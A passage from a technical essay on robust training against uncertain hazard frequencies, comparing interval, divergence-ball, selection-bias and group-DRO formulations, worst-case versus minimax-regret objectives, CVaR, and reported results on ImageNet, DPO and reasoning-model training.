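The projection is trivial for two strata but can be slow for many. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) found that a standard solver needed more than a minute per projection for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so 100,000 training steps would take over two months. They replaced the projection with a penalty. Whenever the frequencies are too far from those in the training data, the next update moves them part of the way back.

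### Which frequencies count as plausible

An interval is the simplest set of plausible frequencies for two strata. The developers can choose each end separately, using the lowest and highest frequencies consistent with their logs and what they know about the labelling errors.

Zhang and colleagues use a divergence ball instead. It contains all class frequencies π that satisfy

Σ π · ln(π / π₀) ≤ r,

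where π₀ is the central distribution and r is the radius. Jian and Yang use a total-variation ball, which limits half the sum of the absolute differences between π and π₀. With two strata, this is just the difference between the two hazard frequencies.

When a hazard is rare, even a small radius can allow frequencies far above the estimate. Around an estimate of 0.001, a total-variation radius of 0.05 allows frequencies up to 5.1%, which is 51 times the estimate. A divergence radius of 0.1, the best value that Zhang and colleagues found for ImageNet, allows up to 3.7%. To reach the interval's upper end of 1%, the developers would need only a total-variation radius of 0.009 or a divergence radius of 0.014, and both balls would also include a frequency of zero.

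Both papers centre their sets on the training frequencies, which doesn't work for a training mix with 20% hazards. Any ball around 20% that is large enough to include the true 0.1% also includes 8.8%, the frequency at which even the best possible agent in the running example has its highest cost. The worst case is then 8.8%. Developers who oversample should instead centre the set on their estimate of p.

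Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues formulated it in 2020, allows every mixture of the strata, from no hazards to only hazards, so the developers don't need to estimate how often hazards occur. In the running example, training again settles at 8.8%, where L_h and L_o are equal. The agent stops in 83% of ordinary situations, and its expected loss is 826 per 1,000 situations at any true frequency.

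*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) instead limits sampling bias among cases with the same visible features x. Among these cases, the chance of entering the data can differ from the average by a factor of at most Γ (gamma), though x itself can affect that chance by any amount. For example, logs may under-represent careless users in ways that nothing in the logs reveals.

This set suits the distinction between visible and hidden hazards because, as in the marked-folders case, the frequency of visible features doesn't matter. Sahoo and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, the best robust rule is the same for any distribution of these features that the training data covers. Γ only has to account for the uncertainty that remains after the agent has observed them.

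They also show that training for this worst case is equivalent to minimising an ordinary average of a modified loss,

L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) · a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) · max(L − a(x), 0),

where a(x) is a cutoff that the model learns along with its predictions. An example with a loss above the cutoff has a weight of Γ, and an example below it has a weight of 1/Γ. With Γ = 10, the cutoff settles where about one example in 11 lies above it at each x. The developers therefore don't have to assign examples to strata.

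One of their examples shows why visible features should be separated from hidden ones. In one group, outcomes are 4 or −4. In another, which makes up three quarters of the data, they are 10 or −10. Two thirds of the outcomes in each group are positive, so a model trained normally predicts 1.33 for the first group and 3.33 for the second. If positive cases may be over-represented, a cautious model should move both predictions towards zero, and with Γ = 1.5 their method moves both to zero. If the set of plausible frequencies also lets the groups' sizes vary within the same factor, the worst case puts more weight on the group with larger errors. Training then lowers the second prediction to 1.0 but leaves the first at 1.33, even though the model could see which group each case belonged to.

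In the running example, suppose the developers weight the mix using the estimate of 0.001, then apply Γ = 10 to allow for errors in it. If the estimated risk at signal x is r, the true risk could be as high as 10r or as low as r/10. The expected loss is then at most 5,000r from carrying on and at most 1 − r/10 from stopping. The agent should therefore stop if r is above about 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 501. This is almost the same rule that the tenfold overestimate produces.

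For each set, the table shows the frequency the agent trains for and the agent's cost per 1,000 situations if the true frequency is 0.001. The lowest possible cost is 217.

| Plausible set | Agent trains for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval from 0.0001 to 0.01 | 1% | 442 |
| Factor of 10 on hidden selection | about 1% | 440 |
| Divergence ball, radius 0.1 around 0.001 | 3.7% | 689 |
| Total-variation ball, radius 0.05 around 0.001 | 5.1% | 742 |
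| All mixtures | 8.8% | 826 |

### Lowest worst cost or smallest regret

Training for the worst case over the interval produces the same over-weighted agent as in earlier sections, which the developers would also get by using the upper end of the range as their estimate. This happens whenever the whole range lies below 8.8%, because the lowest achievable cost rises with the hazard's frequency up to that point.

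Much of this caution comes from the choice of objective. At a frequency of 0.01, even a perfectly weighted agent has a loss of 596 per 1,000 situations, compared with 41 at 0.0001. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore concentrates on the higher frequency, where every agent's loss is high. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) give this as the usual reason for calling the objective too pessimistic. Their paper, *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, extends the selection model from predictions to decisions.

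They also consider minimax regret, which Savage introduced in 1951. For each plausible frequency, it subtracts the cost of the best policy for that frequency and minimises the largest difference that remains. In the running example, a fixed agent's regret is always largest at one end of the interval, because its cost is a straight line and the lowest achievable cost curves below its own peak. Lowering the threshold reduces regret at the upper end and raises it at the lower end. The best compromise makes the two equal:

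0.0001 · L_h + 0.9999 · L_o − 0.041 = 0.01 · L_h + 0.99 · L_o − 0.596.

This requires L_h to exceed L_o by about 56, which happens at a threshold of 0.79. The resulting agent behaves as if about 0.3% of situations were hazards.

| Agent | Stops above | True p = 0.0001 | True p = 0.001 | True p = 0.01 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the estimate of 0.001 | 1.35 | 102 | 217 | 1,371 | 775 |
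| Lowest worst cost | 0.19 | 426 | 442 | 596 | 385 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.79 | 221 | 272 | 777 | 180 |

If the estimated hazard frequency is right, the regret-minimising agent costs 55 more than the best agent, while the agent with the lowest worst-case cost costs 224 more. But if hazards are ten times as common as estimated, the regret-minimising agent costs 180 more than necessary. Developers who can tolerate a loss of 777 but want to avoid needless stops would probably prefer the regret-minimising agent. If a loss above 600 would force them to withdraw the product, they should minimise the worst-case cost.

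Lei and colleagues describe a third objective, which maximises the smallest improvement over an existing policy. If the existing policy is the agent trained for a frequency of 0.001, no other agent can replace it, because all the others do worse at that frequency. If it is the unweighted agent from the 20% mix, the objective selects the agent trained for 0.01, which is better by at least 318 at every frequency in the interval. This objective is useful for deciding whether to replace an agent, but the answer depends on how good the existing agent is.

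The regret calculation also depends on which errors the set allows. If each signal value can have its own error of up to a factor of ten, as in the selection model, the agent whose maximum regret is smallest stops at an estimated risk of about 1 in 2,500. If the estimate is right, its loss is 332, compared with 272 when the same error applies to every signal value. The loss is higher because letting the error vary adds possibilities to the set.

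### Results on trained models

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, whose classes are roughly balanced. The average error was about 24%, but some classes had errors near 80%, so a shift towards those classes could greatly raise the average. After training, the researchers searched for the class frequencies that gave each model its highest error, within a given distance of the training frequencies. Robust training lowered this worst-case error by about 8 percentage points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on new images, so much of the protection did not carry over.

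The method also outperformed training on a fixed set of difficult frequencies. When the researchers used the worst-case frequencies for an ordinary model as weights from the start, the new model did no better on the hard classes and significantly worse on the easy ones. They suggest that it had to fit difficult patterns too early. An existing method that targets the worst class without a limit either adjusted its weights too slowly to matter or became unstable. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images with 100 classes, robust training again improved on the ordinary model, but the unlimited method matched robust training for large shifts.

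Newer evidence from language models is less favourable to reweighting. Jian and Yang started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They divided the examples into six groups by similarity and changed the groups' shares at test time. TPO combines group reweighting with protections against small changes to the prompt and wrong preference labels. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked the responses correctly after the group shift.

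| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting only | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| Protection against label errors only | 82.8% | 78.0% |
| Protection against prompt changes only | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| All three (TPO) | 84.6% | 81.7% |

Reweighting, the only component designed for this shift, improved the worst group by just 0.6 points, while perturbing the prompts improved it by more than four. With a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, reweighting made no real difference to the worst group (83.4% with and without it). The groups came from a clustering algorithm, so they may not have differed in ways that made the weights important. Still, the success of the full method is not good evidence that it protects against wrong group frequencies.

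*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and grouped the problems by how often the model currently solved them. Groups with high average losses had more influence on each update. The researchers used averages because total losses would favour common groups even if those groups were easy. In a separate experiment, they did not reweight the groups but gave difficult ones more attempts per problem, keeping the total number of attempts the same. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

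| Model | Ordinary training | More weight on hard groups | More attempts for hard groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may all overstate performance. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, the single-attempt success rate on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. A simpler form of group DRO reached 37.7% but concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the improved version spread it over about 24.

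The results show that robust weights can speed up learning. They are weaker evidence about hazards, because a difficult problem isn't necessarily a dangerous one, and the right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how common such problems are. A model can get better at hard and easy problems together, but an agent with an ambiguous warning signal can miss fewer hazards only by stopping needlessly more often. Extra attempts helped about as much as extra weight, which suggests that much of the gain came from practising where there was most to learn.

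Panaganti and colleagues show that their weights approximately minimise a softened version of the worst group's loss, (1/η) · ln Σ exp(η · L). When hazards are rare, softening can make an agent more cautious than the strict worst case would, because the formula rewards spreading weight evenly over the groups. With two strata, an even spread means treating half of all situations as hazards. With η = 1 in the running example, the agent would train for a hazard frequency of 29% and cost 951, compared with 826 for the strict worst case. A penalty for moving away from the estimated frequency would not have this effect.

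### Reweighting the worst outcomes

Developers can also do without strata and give more weight to the individual outcomes that turned out worst. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For the worst 10%, CVaR equals the highest average loss that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no weight exceeds 10, so minimizing it is a form of DRO with a very broad set of allowed weights.

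Minimising the average loss in the worst situations is a poor fit for the running example. Even with the correct frequency, the agent that minimises the average loss in the worst 10% of situations always stops. Once it stops needlessly in more than 10% of situations, further needless stops don't raise that average, but each avoided disaster still lowers it. If the developers average over more than about 22% of situations instead, the best agent changes abruptly from the one that always stops, with a cost of 999, to the ordinary one, with a cost of 217.

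*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) adds a tail-risk term to a system of agents that defend a simulated company network. Each attack simulation lasts 500 steps, and the agents should restore machines no more than 50 times because every restoration takes a machine offline. Agents trained only for security exceeded this limit in every simulation. Agents trained with explicit penalties for such side effects exceeded it in 0.3% of simulations. The full system, which added the tail-risk term, exceeded it in 13.8%.

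The comparison does not show that tail-risk weighting was harmful, because the full system also added a model of the attacker, a forecast of how an intrusion would spread and several other parts. The formula is also questionable, since taken literally it makes the worst simulation count less than the others. In each batch of eight simulations, only the one with the lowest return has a non-zero tail-risk term, and the formula subtracts a tenth of that simulation's reward signal.

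The small batch would be a problem even if the sign were reversed. If a disaster occurs in one simulation out of 1,000, a batch of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing one. The worst of the eight is nearly always an ordinary simulation that went badly, so the extra weight rarely goes to the events the developers fear. A stratum of staged hazards avoids this.

### When robust training changes nothing

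In 2018, Hu and colleagues proved that training for the worst case can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. This happens when the set of plausible frequencies includes every reweighting of individual examples within a divergence ball, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst-case loss then depends only on the overall error rate, because moving weight onto errors has the same effect wherever they occur. The classifier with the lowest average error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate.

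If hazards occur with a frequency of 0.001, a classifier that misses every hazard and makes no other mistakes has an error rate of 0.1%. A second classifier that catches every hazard but raises false alarms in 0.5% of ordinary situations has an error rate of about 0.5%. If each example's weight can rise tenfold, the worst-case error rates are 1% and about 5%, so robust training selects the classifier that misses every hazard, as ordinary training does.

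The order of the two classifiers reverses when the interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.01. The first classifier's error rate rises to 1% at the upper end, while the second's stays at about 0.5%. When shifts are restricted to whole strata, the worst case depends on which kinds of error a classifier makes. Hu and colleagues proposed a similar restriction, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it requires knowledge of the domain. Developers who stage hazards already have some of that knowledge.

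Robust training can also be ineffective when the network is large. As with the fading weights described earlier, a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in either stratum, so the choice between them hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues note that their CIFAR-100 network was too small to fit its training data perfectly, and they leave open what happens with larger networks.

### Setting the range

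If the true frequency is 0.001, doubling the upper end of the interval from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the worst-case agent's cost from 442 to 571 and the regret-minimising agent's from 272 to 340. But an interval that is too narrow may exclude the true frequency. If the agents were trained on the original interval and the true frequency were 0.02, the worst-case agent would have a cost of 768 and the regret-minimising agent 1,337, compared with 706 for the best possible agent.

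The easiest way to reduce this cost is to collect a better log. Suppose developers take the 95% confidence interval from correctly labelled tasks as their plausible set and train the agent to minimize its worst-case cost over that set. If they find one hazard in 1,000 tasks, the upper end of the interval is about 0.56% and the agent's cost is 346. With ten hazards in 10,000 tasks, the upper end is 0.18% and the cost falls to 233. With 100 in 100,000, the cost is 219, almost the optimum. These intervals account only for sampling error, so the developers must widen them if a classifier may have mislabelled tasks or the logs come from unusual users.

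Zhang and colleagues found that training with a given radius did not make a model robust to all shifts of that size, even on the training data. Their best results on ImageNet came with a radius of 0.1, although they tested much larger shifts, and training became less stable at larger radii. The training radius may therefore overstate an agent's robustness, so developers should check the finished agent across the whole range of plausible frequencies.

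Wrong stratum labels in the training mix can undermine even a well-chosen range. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 hazards in the 20% mix are labelled "ordinary". Each keeps a weight of about 1.25, so together they count as much as 25 average examples, while the correctly labelled hazards together should count as ten. The agent then trains for a hazard frequency of about 0.35% instead of the 0.1% the developers intend. The projection can't correct this, because it only controls the weight of examples labelled as hazards. Checking the ordinary examples for hidden hazards would probably help more here than refining the interval.

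### Losses that no policy can reduce

Worst-case training raises the weight of a stratum whenever its loss is high, even if the agent can't lower it. Suppose the running example has a third stratum, in which a disk fails and causes a loss of 600 whatever the agent does. If the set allows all mixtures, the worst case is always a world with only disk failures. Every policy, including one that never stops, then has a worst-case loss of 600, so worst-case loss gives no basis for choosing among them. Regret avoids this problem because it subtracts the loss that even the best policy would suffer.

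Noise causes a milder version of the problem. A stratum gains weight when a few of its examples in a batch have high loss by chance, and the exponential in the update magnifies the effect. Zhang and colleagues cap each class's loss at 2 when they update the frequencies. Performance on new images was worse when the cap was much higher or lower, but still better than with ordinary training. Panaganti and colleagues average each group's loss over time and cap the group's weight.

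Jian and Yang treat wrong preference labels as a separate source of uncertainty. They assume that up to a share ρ of the labels may be wrong, with ρ below one half. Their loss is then lowest when the model's preference for the chosen response, on DPO's logarithmic scale, equals ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 5%, that is about 2.9, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing the preference higher. Their method limits how much a wrong label can change the model, but it doesn't show which strata have unreliable labels.

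For one-step decisions like the one in the running example, developers can avoid most of these training problems by using the worst-case calculation after training to set the threshold of the unweighted hazard detector described earlier. A threshold score of 4.7%, which is the one for a frequency of 0.01, minimises the worst cost over the interval. Raising the threshold to 14% minimises the largest regret.
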